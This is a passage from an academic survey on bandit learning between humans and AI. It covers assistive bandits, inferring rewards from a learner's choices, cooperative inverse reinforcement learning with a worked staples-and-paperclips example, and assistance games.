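Chan and colleagues tested only simulated people. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) paired real people with several kinds of bandit agent. The agent made suggestions and the person decided, which reversed the roles in Chan and colleagues' simulations. An agent slightly better than the person could improve her results a lot, but one only as good as she was could make them much worse. Pandya and colleagues also suggest that people explore in different ways and may do better with an agent whose strategy matches their own. This supports the finding from the simulations that individual skill is a poor guide to team performance.

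In *Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams*, Bıyık, Lalitha and colleagues (2021) tested a robot that stacks burgers with a person. The person adds the patty and cheese, the robot adds the tomato and lettuce, and whether the customer likes the burger depends on both. The person can usually tell whether the customer is happy. The robot often misses this and records a reward of 0.

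Their solution is to let the agent that sees more rewards lead. The other agent predicts the leader's next action from its recent ones and uses a UCB rule to choose the best action to go with it. In the version they analyse, the leader repeats every choice once and the follower expects it to repeat its last action. The follower is therefore right in at least half of the rounds, which is enough to keep the team's regret logarithmic. In the study with people, this method improved the team's results, and participants preferred working with it.

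### What choices can reveal about unseen rewards

Helping someone choose well requires less information than learning how much she likes each option. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) consider an observer who tries to estimate each arm's expected payoff from a bandit player's choices. They prove that if the player is expected to pull an arm n times, where n is at least 1, the observer's average error for that arm is at least 1/(16√n).

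Good players are hard to learn from. A player with logarithmic regret pulls a bad arm only about log T times in T rounds. Halving the observer's minimum error requires four times as many pulls of that arm, and therefore T⁴ rounds. An observer that has watched 100 rounds would need to watch 100 million in total.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Suppose we know only that a learner's average regret approaches zero. An observer can then do almost as well as the learner by always predicting that the learner's last action was the best, because the observer makes the same mistakes one step later. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the learner's. But no method can guarantee a good estimate of all the rewards, since a learner that has settled on its favourite film reveals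 little about how much it likes the others.

An observer can learn more if the learner's choices are random in a known way. Suppose the learner picks options with the same exponential formula as the tourist in the signaling bandit, and its reward estimates approach the true values. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an observer can then estimate the rewards from how often the learner picks each option, provided the observer knows how random the learner is and the sum of all the rewards.

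*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) estimates what the learner currently believes, which may differ from the truth. It assumes the observer can estimate the probability of each choice. The observer can also work out how uncertain the learner is about each arm, because in the paper's model that uncertainty depends only on known starting assumptions and the number of pulls.

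Suppose the learner is equally uncertain about two arms, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each, and picks one of them 84% of the time. In one version of the model, it then rates that arm about 0.2 higher than the other. The method becomes unreliable when the learner picks the same arm almost every time. Choice probabilities of 99.9% and 99.99% correspond to differences of 0.62 and 0.74, but an observer would need thousands of choices to tell them apart.

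Recommendation systems face this problem when users click on items but don't report how much they enjoyed them. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a user who is still learning and rejects an item only if another is clearly better given what she has seen. The system can find her best item, but the number of recommendations it needs grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of error. If it saw her rewards, the number would grow only with log(1/δ). Reducing δ from 10% to 0.1% multiplies the main term by 100 instead of 3.

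### When acting well is a poor demonstration

The assistive bandit changes one assumption of a broader framework that *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from what she does, usually on the assumption that she is acting as well as she can. In the cooperative version, a person and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows how rewards depend on their actions, so she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. As in Stone and Kraus's model, the informed agent may have to give up some immediate reward to teach, but here we design the learner.

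In the paper's example, the person makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. The robot assumes that she makes whatever is worth most to her at that moment. If she makes two staples, it infers that θ is below 0.5, probably well below, and makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, it infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each.

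| She makes | Worth | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 herself to gain 4.10 from the robot's work. The robot's inference is slightly wrong, but it leads to the right action.

For any θ, making one of each gives a total of 51 and making two staples gives 92(1 − θ). She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. Someone acting only for immediate reward would do so only at θ = 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that a person's best way to teach a robot isn't always to act as she optimally would by herself, even if the robot expects her to.

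They also tested this in a simulated grid world, where a person steers the robot for the first half of the game and the robot then continues alone from a random position. If she only maximises her own reward, she steers it to the best spot and keeps it there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. A more instructive route also visits other good areas. Over 500 random reward functions, robots that saw instructive routes lost significantly less reward. The robots did best when they expected the person's behaviour to be somewhat noisy, and worse when they expected it to be perfect or completely random.

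People also adapt their behaviour in this way. In two experiments in *Showing versus Doing*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues, people acted differently when showing someone a task than when just doing it, as a model of deliberate teaching predicted. Standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms also learned better from the people who were showing, although these algorithms aren't designed for deliberate teaching.

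Researchers now often call these models assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward settings, whereas earlier studies had around ten or fewer. But the person in these games usually still knows what she wants, as in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026). *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets her preferences change from round to round, but she still knows them in every round, and the assistant also receives the reward.
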